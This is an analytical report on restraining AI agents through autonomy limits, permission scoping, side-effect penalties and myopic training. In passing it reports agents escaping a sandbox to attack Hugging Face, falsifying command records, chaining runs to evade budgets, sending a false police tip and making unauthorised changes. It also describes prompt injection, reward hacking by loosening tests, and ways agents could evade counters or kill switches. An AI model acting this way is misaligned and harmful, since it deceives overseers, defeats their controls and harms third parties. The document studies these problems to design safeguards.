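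Shorter runs also wouldn't solve the problems of faulty graders, falsified records or unknown causes in training. The benchmark results don't show how much shorter runs would improve accuracy, because none of the studies divided the same work into runs of different lengths. RCTA did no better on logs of 64 to 129 steps than on logs of more than 220, so a modest cut in length might not help it.

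## Limiting how long an agent may act alone

Shorter runs give people more chances to stop a mistake before other work depends on it, and a law could require them. In *Position*, Takayuki Osogami (2025) of IBM Research in Tokyo proposes that governments regulate agents by their autonomy limit, the maximum number of actions an agent takes in a row without human intervention. His main concern is human extinction and other irreversible catastrophes. He agrees with Cohen and colleagues that nobody should build long-term planning agents (LTPAs) and that a dangerous agent may behave well in tests.

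### Osogami's rule

Osogami calls a sequence of actions acceptable if its risk of causing such a catastrophe is low, and strongly acceptable if the risk is very low. In the simplest version of his rule, an agent may take T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions are strongly acceptable. If the shop's agent has a good enough record with a limit of 99 actions, the regulator can allow 100. An agent that reaches its limit before finishing can consult a person and continue under careful supervision.

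Osogami reasons that people design the set of actions an agent can take, so they can leave out any that are dangerous in themselves, such as launching a nuclear weapon. A few harmless actions in a row are probably still harmless. But over thousands or millions of actions chosen to reach a goal, each may move the world a little further from its normal state, until an ordinary action does serious damage. Osogami's claim is that the number of dangerous sequences grows with length, not that every longer sequence is more dangerous.

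Existing rules rely mostly on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Osogami would keep such thresholds but considers them insufficient, because much of an agent's reasoning ability now comes from computation done while it is working. Measuring that computation instead is also problematic, because models differ widely in how efficiently they use it, and it is unclear where one computation ends when an agent can store a result and use it later.

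Other researchers have tried to limit an agent's impact on its surroundings, for instance by penalising it for making some states of the world unreachable. These methods require someone to observe the world's state, and so far they work only in fairly simple environments. Nobody can list every feature of the real world that might signal a coming catastrophe, but a log can record every action. Osogami's rule therefore ignores the starting state, so a permitted sequence of actions has to be acceptable from any state that people would normally encounter without the agent.

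Osogami suggests counting only actions with tangible effects, such as calls to outside software or interactions with machines and people. Generating a word or updating a plan would not count. He leaves open exactly which actions to count, and this choice could change the total a great deal. If the shop's agent reads twenty logs for every setting it changes, a limit of 100 actions would allow fewer than five changes if reading counts and 100 if it doesn't.

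For several agents working together, Osogami replaces the sequence with an action graph, which records all the agents' actions and how they depend on each other. If one agent takes 60 actions and passes its results to two others that take 40 each, the graph contains 140 actions, although no agent took more than 60. A graph of N actions is acceptable once all graphs of N − 1 actions are strongly acceptable. A central controller could count the actions, but agents without one would have to report their actions to each other.

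Before deploying an agent, a company would tell the regulator which actions the agent may take alone, what its autonomy limit is and how to count towards it. The company would also provide evidence that sequences of actions shorter than the limit are safe. Limits would vary by type of agent, since an agent that controls machinery poses different risks from one that writes documents.

### The evidence a limit needs

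No regulator could test every sequence of actions an agent might take. An agent with 50 possible actions at each step has about 10^17 possible sequences of ten actions. Regulators therefore have to rely on a sample of runs, which can support a claim about the average risk per run but not about every possible sequence.

Suppose each run independently has a probability p of causing a serious incident. The chance of n runs without one is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below p, a company needs enough clean runs to bring this chance down to 5%:

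n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Medical statisticians use the same result for rare side effects. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) describes it as the rule of three, which puts the upper 95% bound on an event's probability at about 3/n after n trials without the event. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). After ten runs without an event, the exact bound is 26% and the rule of three gives 30%, but over thousands of runs the two are nearly equal.

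The table shows how long a company would need to collect the evidence with 10,000 copies of an agent working at once.

| Risk per run to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time with one-hour runs | Time with week-long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 hour | 1 week |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 30 hours | 30 weeks |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 12.5 days | 5.7 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 34 years | 5,700 years |

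Showing that an agent causes an incident in fewer than one in a million runs would take 3 million runs if none occurred, and about 4.7 million if one did. Self-driving cars face the same problem. *Certified Control* (2021) reports that they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Waymo, a leading company, had claimed 20 million miles by then.

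The calculation also assumes that nothing important changes while the evidence accumulates. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) notes that simple models of this kind may apply to an unchanging vehicle in statistically unchanging conditions. Companies replace their AI models within months, so a model would be obsolete long before it completed 5.7 years of tests. Evidence from another setting helps only a little. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a car had completed 200 scenarios without failure in a new setting. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from an earlier setting raised confidence in its safety only from 84% to 90%, and adding more would have made little difference.

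A more practical approach comes from aviation, where confidence can be built in stages. Flight tests might provide only about 1,000 flights, while all the aircraft of one type may eventually make hundreds of millions. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months of a small fleet, whose record then helps to justify the next six months of a larger one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar method for self-driving cars, called confidence bootstrapping. Osogami's rule also proceeds in stages, but its evidence has to support a larger inference, because a longer run can make possible things that no shorter run could achieve, whereas the aircraft keep making the same kind of flight.

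This matters most for an agent that is waiting for an opportunity. If it could not take control of anything important within 99 actions, it would have no reason to try, so even millions of clean runs of that length would be weak evidence of how it would behave in runs long enough for it to succeed. Osogami himself warns that an agent might behave harmlessly until a date set in advance, in which case clean runs before that date would not reveal the problem, however many there were.

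A regulator also can't measure the risk of extinction by counting extinctions, so it would have to count milder incidents. Osogami suggests that an agent could qualify as strongly acceptable if it shows no symptoms of unacceptable behaviour for a certain period. The July attack on Hugging Face would clearly be such a symptom. But nobody knows how many break-ins to expect for each catastrophe, so a regulator can't use a low rate of break-ins to estimate the risk that concerns Osogami.

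### How small increases in risk add up

Suppose a regulator accepted any one-action increase in the limit that raised the risk per run by no more than one in a million. By the time the limit reached 10,000 actions, the risk could have reached 1%. If the regulator instead accepted any increase in the limit that raised the risk by no more than 1% of its current level, the risk could grow 2.7-fold over 100 extensions and about 21,000-fold over 1,000.

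Osogami's formal version avoids this by keeping the standard fixed. Let g be an unknown measure of danger, scaled so that a sequence is acceptable when g ≤ 0. He assumes that two sequences a distance ε apart differ in danger by at most ε. If adding one action moves a sequence by ε, and all sequences of length T − 1 have g ≤ −ε, then those of length T have g ≤ 0 and are acceptable. Before raising the limit again, the regulator needs new evidence that sequences of length T also have g ≤ −ε. If danger keeps rising with length, some sequences will eventually have g > −ε, and the limit will stop growing.

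The regulator then has to repeat the test at every length, and an agent whose risk is below the ceiling will often fail it. If the ceiling is one in a million and an agent's true risk is half that, the agent has only a 22% chance of completing three million runs without an incident. To pass 95% of the time, an agent must have a true risk nearly 60 times below the ceiling. Allowing repeated attempts makes it more likely that an agent that is too risky will pass. An agent whose risk is exactly at the ceiling has a 5% chance of passing each time, so a company allowed 14 attempts would have a better than even chance of getting it approved.

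The assumption that one more action adds only a little danger is also doubtful. In the earlier example, copying the customer table to a test server did no harm until the agent opened that server to the internet. Osogami wants to regulate sequences of actions because harmless actions can combine to cause harm, but his formal argument works only if that danger builds up gradually.

### Ways around a limit

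Developers may split a long task into short runs for reasons unrelated to regulation. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) did this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to a language model worked out one move, and a program passed the resulting position to the next call. For every move, the program collected answers until one led the others by a set number of votes. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

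If each answer is right with probability p and all the wrong answers agree, the chance that voting picks the right one is

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With 99% accuracy per answer, a lead of three votes would give a 34% chance of getting every move right, and a lead of four would give 99%. An ordinary run with the same accuracy would almost certainly fail within a few hundred moves. Splitting the task therefore made the system much more capable. No single agent acted more than once, so a limit on each agent would have had no effect. Under Osogami's action graph, the whole puzzle would count as one piece of work if the regulator treated the moves as actions. The method of Meyerson and colleagues assumes that someone has already divided the task into steps, which is much harder when the task is to fix an unfamiliar fault in a company's software.

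An agent can also save notes for a new run to continue from, so the shop's agent, if limited to 100 actions per run, can still take 10,000 over 100 runs. One of OpenAI's July agents did something similar when it handed its notes to a successor with a larger budget. Osogami's rule covers only starting states that people would normally encounter without the agent, but each new run starts from a state that earlier runs created. If an earlier run left the customer table on the test server, the next could expose it with its first action.

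Osogami objects to measuring computation because an agent can store its results for later use, but the same objection applies to his own rule, since one run can leave notes or files for later ones. A regulator could close this gap by counting every action since a person last reviewed the work, including actions in those earlier runs. It would also have to define what counts as a review, because if clicking "continue" is enough, an agent could take 10,000 actions with 100 clicks.

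The company that provides the model may be unable to track how long an agent has acted alone. Anthropic says it can group requests into sessions in Claude Code, its own product, but has no reliable way to do so for its customers' agents. The customer who runs the scaffold would usually have to do the counting, and has the most to gain from undercounting.

Cooperation between agents is harder still to limit, and Osogami says he has no solution for agents that end up working together by chance. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used the July message board, so a limit of 1,000 actions each would have allowed 1.2 million actions in total. If an action graph had counted their actions together, they would have exceeded any sensible limit much sooner. But that would have required someone to know that the agents were communicating, and OpenAI's incident responders did not. Some of the agents also falsified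 records of their own commands, so a regulator could not rely on agents reporting their actions to each other. Linking every pair of agents that might have influenced each other would be too broad, because two agents that read the same public web page would then share one limit.

Counting actions is also unreliable when a single action can contain a program. One command can start a script that makes 10,000 changes, or schedule the script to run next week, after the agent has stopped. Osogami argues that an agent is not ready for deployment if its action space is so open-ended that nobody can ensure each action is safe. An unrestricted command line, a standard tool for coding agents, seems to fail this test, so his rule would also need limits on tools and permissions.

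Limiting how long an agent may act alone gives people more chances to notice harm that builds up slowly, but it does little against harm that takes only a few actions, such as Claude Haiku 4.5's false tip to the police. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* pointed out in 2023 that an agent could also get around a ban on an action by sending one email that persuades a person to take it.

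### Simpler limits

The same OpenAI paper proposed making agents "time out" at intervals until a person reviews and reauthorises them, to prevent them from running unsupervised for longer than anyone intended. Companies would not first have to prove that every shorter run is safe, so time limits are much easier to introduce than Osogami's rule. However, nothing ensures that the chosen interval is safe.

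A limit on clock time lets a fast agent do more than a slow one. In an hour, an agent that acts once a minute takes 60 actions, one that acts ten times a minute takes 600, and a hundred copies of the faster one take 60,000. A spending limit covers all copies that draw on the same account, but not a script that runs for days without calling a model. A limit on the number of actions is unaffected by speed, but an agent can easily get around it by packing more into each action. Companies could reasonably set all three limits.

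OpenAI and Anthropic offer optional spending limits. According to Guildwise HQ's *Provider spend caps as the last brake for an AI agent team* (2026), OpenAI's spending alerts only notify the customer, while a separate hard limit makes further requests fail. Anthropic lets customers set a monthly cap for the whole organisation and lower ones for individual workspaces. These limits apply to total spending across runs, so one agent could use the month's allowance in a single run without exceeding any of them.

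Anyone who limits an agent must also decide what happens if the counter breaks. Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, built controls that included a step cap, a spending ceiling and a pause that ends only with human approval. He recommends that such controls "fail closed", meaning that the agent stops if the control stops working. An agent that can carry on after its counter crashes is no longer limited, and it has an incentive to crash the counter.

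An abrupt stop can do damage too. If the shop's agent reaches its limit halfway through moving the sales records to a new database, the records may be split between the old database and the new one. A compulsory checkpoint avoids this if the developer puts it at a natural break, such as after a tested backup and before the move. Unlike a budget, it also forces someone to look at the work. If reviews come every 1,000 actions and the agent goes wrong at a random point between them, it takes about 500 more actions on average before anyone catches the problem, even if the reviewer always notices it. OpenAI's 2023 paper did not settle how to stop such reviews from becoming a "rubber stamp", but mentioned a minimum review time as one possibility.

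Budgets and checkpoints restrain an agent from outside, and an agent with a longer-term goal has a reason to get rid of them. Osogami therefore suggests building the limit into the agent's objective, so that the agent either finishes in time or shuts itself down. In the earlier example, spending 20 steps on gaining administrator rights paid off only in tasks longer than 100 steps. An agent whose goal really expires at step 100 gains nothing from spending those steps or from disabling the counter. But writing a deadline into the instructions doesn't guarantee that a trained agent will stop pursuing the task when the deadline passes. Osogami lists making agents halt reliably as an unsolved problem. A deadline could also encourage cheating, since agents cheat more when they are stuck, and an agent running out of steps may see a shortcut as its only way to finish.

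Some proposals would limit autonomy without counting steps or hours. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) suggests certificates that cap an agent's level of autonomy, however long it runs. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) would measure how rigid an agent's preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues goals, and would set stricter limits for riskier uses. These traits are closer than run length to what makes a long run dangerous. An agent that sorts files for a week may be harmless, while a persistent agent could be a problem within an hour. However, it is already possible to count an agent's actions, whereas measuring these traits from the model's internal activity, as the second proposal requires, is still a hypothesis.

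### What developers and laws require

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve every action, which is an autonomy limit of one action. Many users switch this setting off. Anthropic reports that among its own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Claude Code also stops by itself, most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops) and less often to get approval before acting (11%). These stops serve some of the purpose of checkpoints, but the agent decides when they happen.

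OpenAI described models that work alone for hours, days or weeks. Yet even after its long-running model escaped a sandbox, the company did not list a maximum run length among its new safeguards.

None of the laws and bills that Osogami reviewed in 2025 limited how long an agent may run either. The EU AI Act's compute threshold triggers duties such as technical documentation. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but not to do so after a set time. Laws passed since Osogami's review may set such a limit.

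Liability rules could influence run length without setting a time limit. A policy brief from the think tank interface proposes five levels of autonomy for agents. At the lower levels, where the user supervises closely, the user would remain largely responsible for harm. At higher levels, responsibility would shift towards the developer, as it does under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act once a car can largely drive itself. A developer who had to pay for damage caused by an agent running unsupervised for a week would have a financial reason to limit how long it can run alone.

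## Limiting what an agent may do and reach

Blocking Claude Haiku 4.5 from submitting web forms would have prevented its false tip to the police, but limiting its number of actions probably would not have. Blocking form submission restricts the agent's scope, meaning its tasks, tools, data and permissions. Most scope limits apply least privilege, an old rule of computer security under which a person or program gets only the access the job requires.

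### How developers limit scope

Suppose the shop owner wants the nightly report repaired. A developer can start a new copy of the agent just for this job, in a sandbox that contains the report program, its log and a practice database with invented customers. The agent has no email, no internet access and no password for the live system. It proposes a repair, which a programmer tests and installs, keeping the old version as a backup. The owner must approve any action that can't be undone, such as emailing customers. When the job is done, the developer deletes this copy of the agent.

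Many agents have far more access than their tasks need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to summarise the open issues in one GitHub project, which takes two read-only tools. If the user logs it in with a common type of access token, the agent gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every project the user can reach. An attacker can exploit this access through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the agent will read. In one reported attack, an instruction in a public project led an agent to publish its user's private projects. A token that allowed the agent to read only the public project would have prevented this.

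That attack needed private data, text from a stranger and a way to send information out, all at once. Taking away a permission doesn't remove what the agent has already read from its context, so Parkinson and colleagues would treat the agent as still having any of the three it has had, until someone discards that context. Under this rule, an agent that read the customer table on Monday and a stranger's web page on Tuesday could not send an email on Friday. Starting a fresh copy for each task avoids the problem, unless the old copy's notes carry the private data over.

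Developers also have to decide which actions need approval. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes how the software company Dayos did this for its internal IT requests. Dayos rated each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

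| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user confirms, with regular audits of a sample |
| 30% | Failed connections between programs | Diagnose and propose a repair, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, new software releases | Nothing |

This reserves engineers' attention for the requests where it matters most. But granting an access request is not always fully reversible. If the agent lets the wrong person into a folder, Dayos can withdraw the access but can't take back files that person has already copied.

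### Whether agents are easier to contain than employees

The journalist Timothy Lee argues in *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* (Understanding AI) that companies can control agents much as they control staff. He tried approving Claude Code's actions one by one, but often didn't understand the requests and soon gave blanket permission for many common commands. His experience seems typical, since Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users approved 93% of such requests.

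Lee has more confidence in least privilege, which he thinks is easier to apply to agents than to people. An employee does many jobs in a week, and nobody can foresee which files they will need, so strict limits get in the way. With agents, a company can start a separate copy for each job and give it only the access that job requires. If the result is bad, the company deletes the copy and tries again.

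People would then review the work before using it, as software teams already do with their colleagues' code. Lee doubts that competition will force companies to stop doing this review. An agent might design a factory in five minutes, but building it takes months, so a week of review adds little to the total time.

His argument works best for tasks an agent can do on a copy, such as writing code. Much office work involves changing systems that other people are using. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks in a simulated office with email, calendars and support tickets. The agents made a change the user had not authorised in 15.2% of runs. The rate was 9.4% when the item to change stood alone, but 21–22% when it was linked to others, like one meeting in a series or a customer's email with a related internal ticket. Some agents that were asked only to answer the email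 also commented on the ticket.

Agents did worst when a request was ambiguous. In 38.8% of those runs, they changed something without asking which item the user meant, although their instructions required them to ask. The benchmark counts every such change as a violation, even if the agent guessed right, so the figures measure how often agents overstepped rather than how often they caused harm.

The agent needs the email tool for its task, so removing the tool would not solve this. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore applies least privilege to each use of a tool as well as to the list of tools, limiting details such as the recipient, the file or the amount of money. This would prevent the extra comment on the ticket, but it would not help with an ambiguous request, because nobody can set the right recipient in advance without knowing whom the user meant.

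Lee also assumes that someone can tell what a task will need. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested how well software can do this, using 600 invented tasks at a fictional company with 15 types of permission. Noyan measured how much each method reduced exposure compared with an agent that had all 15, giving riskier permissions more weight. Limiting each agent to its department's permissions reduced the weighted exposure by 27.9%. Adding a small language model that read each task description and predicted which permissions the task needed increased the reduction to 84.4%.

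The result supports Lee's claim that limits for a single task can be much tighter than limits for a whole job. But the 84.4% includes permissions the model removed by mistake. The model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 11%, but granted unnecessary permissions more often. Neither model met the standard for real use that Noyan set beforehand.

Long tasks make it harder to set a tight scope in advance. If a job has ten stages, and at each one the agent has an independent 11% chance of lacking a permission it needs, it has a 69% chance of getting stuck at least once. An agent making a repair may also discover on the second day that the fault is in another team's system, which nobody could have known to include in a description written on the first day. And an agent that gets stuck may look for a way around the limit, as in the office experiments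 by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues. An agent with a tight scope therefore needs an approved way to ask for more.

Parkinson and colleagues propose letting agents buy temporary access with a limited budget, within bounds the owner has set. Permission to write would cost more than permission to read, and permission to administer a system would cost even more. The price would also rise as the agent came closer to a forbidden combination. It would be 1.5 times as high with one of the three ingredients of the GitHub attack and three times as high with two, and no budget could buy the third. Nobody has tested the scheme yet, and an agent has no built-in reason to save its budget. However, a separate program would enforce the limits, so they would hold even if the agent spent carelessly.

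One reader of Lee's article raised the more basic objection that a sandbox works only if the agent can't break out, and human approval works only if the agent can't talk people into bad plans. Lee replied that he doesn't really believe in superintelligence, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face got out of their isolated environment without being superintelligent. Their escape is a good reason to reject his claim that people need not closely monitor an agent in a sandbox. The sandbox is still worth using because it stops less capable or less determined agents and limits what an honest mistake can damage.

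### AI built for bounded tasks

Permissions restrain an agent from outside, but an older idea is to build an AI whose goals are themselves limited. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, developed this idea on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment. His *Task-directed AGI* describes an artificial general intelligence that carries out a series of human orders, each achievable with limited effort and resources. The alternative is a "Sovereign", which pursues long-term goals on its own judgment.

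A task-directed AI could ask its users questions as it worked, and would need only enough power for the task. People would also have less to explain to it. Describing the task of curing cancer without killing patients is difficult, but probably easier than describing everything people value.

Yudkowsky's main worry is that a limited task can still reward an agent for doing ever more to complete it. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* illustrates this with the sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broomstick scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 pm, and 0 otherwise. The goal covers one cauldron and has a deadline and a maximum score. But a broomstick that maximises its expected score can never be completely sure it has succeeded, because its camera might be faulty. If another bucket would raise its confidence from 99.9% to 99.99%, it will pour one,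 and it will keep pouring until the workshop floods.

By the same reasoning, the shop's agent could finish the repair and then copy itself to a second server in case the first one fails before the report is due. Today's agents usually stop when the work looks finished, so they are not pure maximisers. But if training rewards only a correct report and does not penalise extra effort, it will favour an agent that succeeds 99.9% of the time over one that succeeds 99% of the time, whatever methods they use.

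A partial solution is satisficing, in which the AI accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. The broomstick can then fill the cauldron and stop. But the rule also allows flooding the workshop, which has at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron too. Limiting the AI's abilities instead is difficult because, as Arbital's *Limited AGI* points out, many specific skills come from the same general ones. For example, repairing a login system requires much of the same knowledge as breaking into one.

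In comments on the article on task-directed AGI, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that such an AI would need people for every medium- or long-term decision, which would soon become impractical. He preferred an AI that predicts what people would tell it to do and asks only occasionally. Yudkowsky thought it would probably be much easier to make an AI do a task with few side effects than to make it predict people that well. Christiano's approach risks wrong guesses, a risk that the agents took on a small scale when they guessed which email a user meant, though he expected such mistakes to be mostly harmless.

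In a 2019 report on "comprehensive AI services", K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether advanced AI has to be an agent. He described many separate systems that each do a bounded job, such as translating, designing, testing or developing new services. He argued that together they could do anything a superintelligent agent could, without any of them having open-ended goals. In the shop, one service might read the log, another suggest a repair and a third test it, while the owner decides what to do next.

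The owner will also want to automate the choice of which service to call, but a program that makes that choice, sees the result and chooses again is an agent. Companies have largely taken this approach, giving one general model many tools. Limiting each part of a system also doesn't guarantee that the whole stays within limits. Each of the July agents had a single task with a fixed budget, but together they ran a project that none of them had been assigned.

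### Penalising side effects

An agent with a bounded goal can still cause harmful side effects, such as a flooded workshop. Developers could try to penalise these effects, but listing them all is impossible, so Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) looked for a general measure of impact in *Conservative Agency*. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue other goals.

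Write R for the task's reward and R_1 to R_N for the rewards of some other goals, called auxiliary goals. Q_i(s, a) is the highest return the agent could get under auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The agent is then trained on

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

The first sum adds up how much the action changes the agent's prospects under each auxiliary goal, compared with doing nothing. Dividing by the second sum puts the change on a standard scale, and λ sets how heavily the result counts. In the example below, λ is 1, each action earns a task reward of 1, and there are three auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing.

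| Action | Value of the three goals afterwards | Total change | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the login | 10, 10, 9 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Take administrator rights and repair the login | 14, 15, 13 | 12 | 0.60 |
| Delete the database and build a new one | 10, 4, 0 | 16 | 0.47 |

The penalty covers gains as well as losses, so it discourages the agent from acquiring power. If it covered only losses, an agent would incur no penalty for avoiding shutdown, since staying on helps it achieve most goals.

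Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds, where an agent had to reach a square without causing irreversible side effects, such as pushing a crate into a corner. Randomly generated auxiliary goals worked even if they didn't resemble what the designers cared about, and as few as five could be enough, because an action that does lasting damage tends to affect many goals at once.

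The simplest version failed when the agent could disable its own off-switch. It compared disabling the switch with doing nothing for one step. An agent that waits one step can still disable the switch on the next, so the two choices looked almost equally good for its future, and the penalty was only 1. Comparing disabling the switch with being shut down would have given a penalty of 1/(1−γ), or 250 at the discount factor used. Simulating several steps of inaction solves this, but the agent then needs an accurate model of its surroundings.

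The main obstacle outside grid worlds is computing the Q values, because the agent has to learn how well it could do at every auxiliary goal as well as at its own task. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applied the method to SafeLife, a game in which small disturbances can spread in complicated patterns. Learning random goals would have taken far too much data, so the researchers used a neural network to produce a single auxiliary goal that was easier to learn. On a company's servers, the agent would have to estimate what it could achieve over days or weeks after each possible command. Doing nothing may also be a poor standard of safety there, for instance when the agent is halfway through moving a database.

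Overman and Bayati (2026) point out in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* that the original method also gives no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee about how often harm will occur. Their variant replaces the Q values with scores from AI reviewers and raises λ whenever a harmful action gets through. They tested it on code from an agent that had a 50% chance of being told to plant a security flaw in each of its most thorough solutions. Always using the most thorough solution solved 29% of problems but let flawed code through in 55% of cases. With a target of 5%, the variant let flawed code through in 5.0% of cases but solved only 14.3% of problems, not much more than the 12% solved by always using the agent's minimal attempt.

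The variant makes the idea usable with language models but loses the connection to power. It compares reviewers' opinions of two actions, not what the agent could do after each, so it would miss a gain in access that the reviewers didn't notice. It also learns from observed harm, and Overman and Bayati caution that it is less suitable for very rare catastrophes.

### Proposals for policy

Policymakers could regulate how much an agent decides for itself, what it can reach, or both. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that would cap an agent's autonomy. They define five levels of autonomy by what the user still has to do.

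| Level | User's role | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The owner runs the repair and asks the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the owner can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the owner for advice |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or before a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | The owner can only watch or switch the agent off |

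*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats an agent's level of autonomy as a design choice, so a very capable agent can still work at level 1, the lowest. The paper proposes that an outside body test the agent before issuing a certificate, which the developer would have to renew after changing the agent's tools or environment.

An agent's autonomy level tells us little about how dangerous it is unless we also know what it can reach. A level 5 agent with only a calculator is harmless, but a level 4 agent with the company's bank password could do harm, especially if its user approves everything. Feng and colleagues recognise that access and the user's attention both matter, and warn that a misaligned agent could exploit an inattentive user. They also want to keep capability and autonomy separate, but their proposed test measures capability, because it gives an agent level 5 if it can pass the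 tasks without help.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, would rule out the highest level of autonomy. They worked at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents later attacked. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. After reviewing how autonomy affects 14 values, from accuracy to privacy, they conclude that risks to people grow as users give up control. Developers can block dangerous functions when they have written all the code an agent can use, but they can't foresee every breach once the agent writes its own. The researchers found no clear benefit from full autonomy that would justify the risks. They cite as a warning a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported over 2,000 Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by checking other systems.

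The definition is the weak point of this argument. Coding agents routinely write and run new code, so a ban on that would cover some of the most widely used agents. If "beyond predefined constraints" exempts agents that run code inside a sandbox, the ban covers much less and depends on how well the sandbox contains them. Feng and colleagues also describe cases where full autonomy might be justified, such as in a closed environment or for work so complex that human intervention would make it worse. But the attack on Hugging Face, the kind of harm Mitchell and colleagues warned about, began in an environment that OpenAI believed was closed.

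Singapore's government announced a guidance framework for AI agents in January 2026, which MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) called the first comprehensive guide of its kind. IMDA revised it in May after comments from more than 60 companies. Following it is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

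IMDA considers an agent's reach separately from its freedom to decide, which avoids the main weakness of a single scale. It recommends giving agents only the access they need, and using access controls to make forbidden tools unavailable instead of relying on a prompt that tells the agent not to use them. It also recommends that nobody be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. IMDA wants people to approve irreversible, high-stakes and unusual actions, and organisations to check that these approvals remain meaningful. It acknowledges that current permission systems mostly assume fixed permissions, and have trouble with agents that serve several people or start sub-agents.

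The framework leaves each organisation to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. An organisation will naturally think first of its own losses, but outsiders may suffer the harm. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how OpenAI ran its test. Legal accountability helps only if the victim can find out whose agent was responsible, and at first even OpenAI did not know. Binding limits on scope would be hard to write, because even Noyan's models often misjudged what a short task needed. Some of IMDA's other recommendations would be easier to require, such as giving every agent a unique identity, linking it to an accountable person or department, and logging what it does.

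## Training agents to plan only a short way ahead

Developers can restrain an agent after training by limiting its run length, tools and permissions. They can also change the training so that the agent has less reason to plan far ahead, even when its tasks are long. Myopic training does this by not reinforcing actions for their later consequences. The simplest version sets the discount factor γ to 0, so that each action is reinforced only for its immediate reward.

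By itself, this fails on most long tasks, because useful early steps bring no immediate reward. When the shop's agent reads the report program's log, the reward comes only once the report works, many steps later. With γ = 0, training would not favour reading the log over doing nothing, so the agent needs some other sign that the step was useful.

### Replacing later rewards with a forecast

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) that an overseer supply this sign. The overseer, a person or an AI model, forecasts how useful each step will be for the rest of the task, and the agent receives the forecast as part of its reward for that step.

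In state s_t, ordinary RL looks for the action a that maximises

r(s_t, a) + the expected value of γr_(t+1) + γ²r_(t+2) + …

MONA replaces everything after the first term with the overseer's forecast, r_A:

r(s_t, a) + r_A(s_t, a)

Suppose the shop's agent can begin either by reading the log or by loosening the test that will later check the report. Reading the log leads to a pass in 70% of attempts, and loosening the test leads to a pass every time. Ordinary RL without a discount values the two steps at 0.7 and 1, so it teaches the agent to loosen the test. Under MONA, neither step gets credit for the later pass. If the overseer scores reading the log at 0.6 and loosening the test at 0.1, because that edit has no obvious purpose, training favours reading the log. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the edit as cheating, as long as it sees no good reason to make the edit.

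MONA targets hacks in which one step sets up another. It does not prevent hacks that take a single step, such as writing code that returns a memorised answer for each test input. Farquhar's co-author David Lindner argues that single-step hacks are easier to catch, because an agent has fewer ways to mislead an overseer in one step than in ten.

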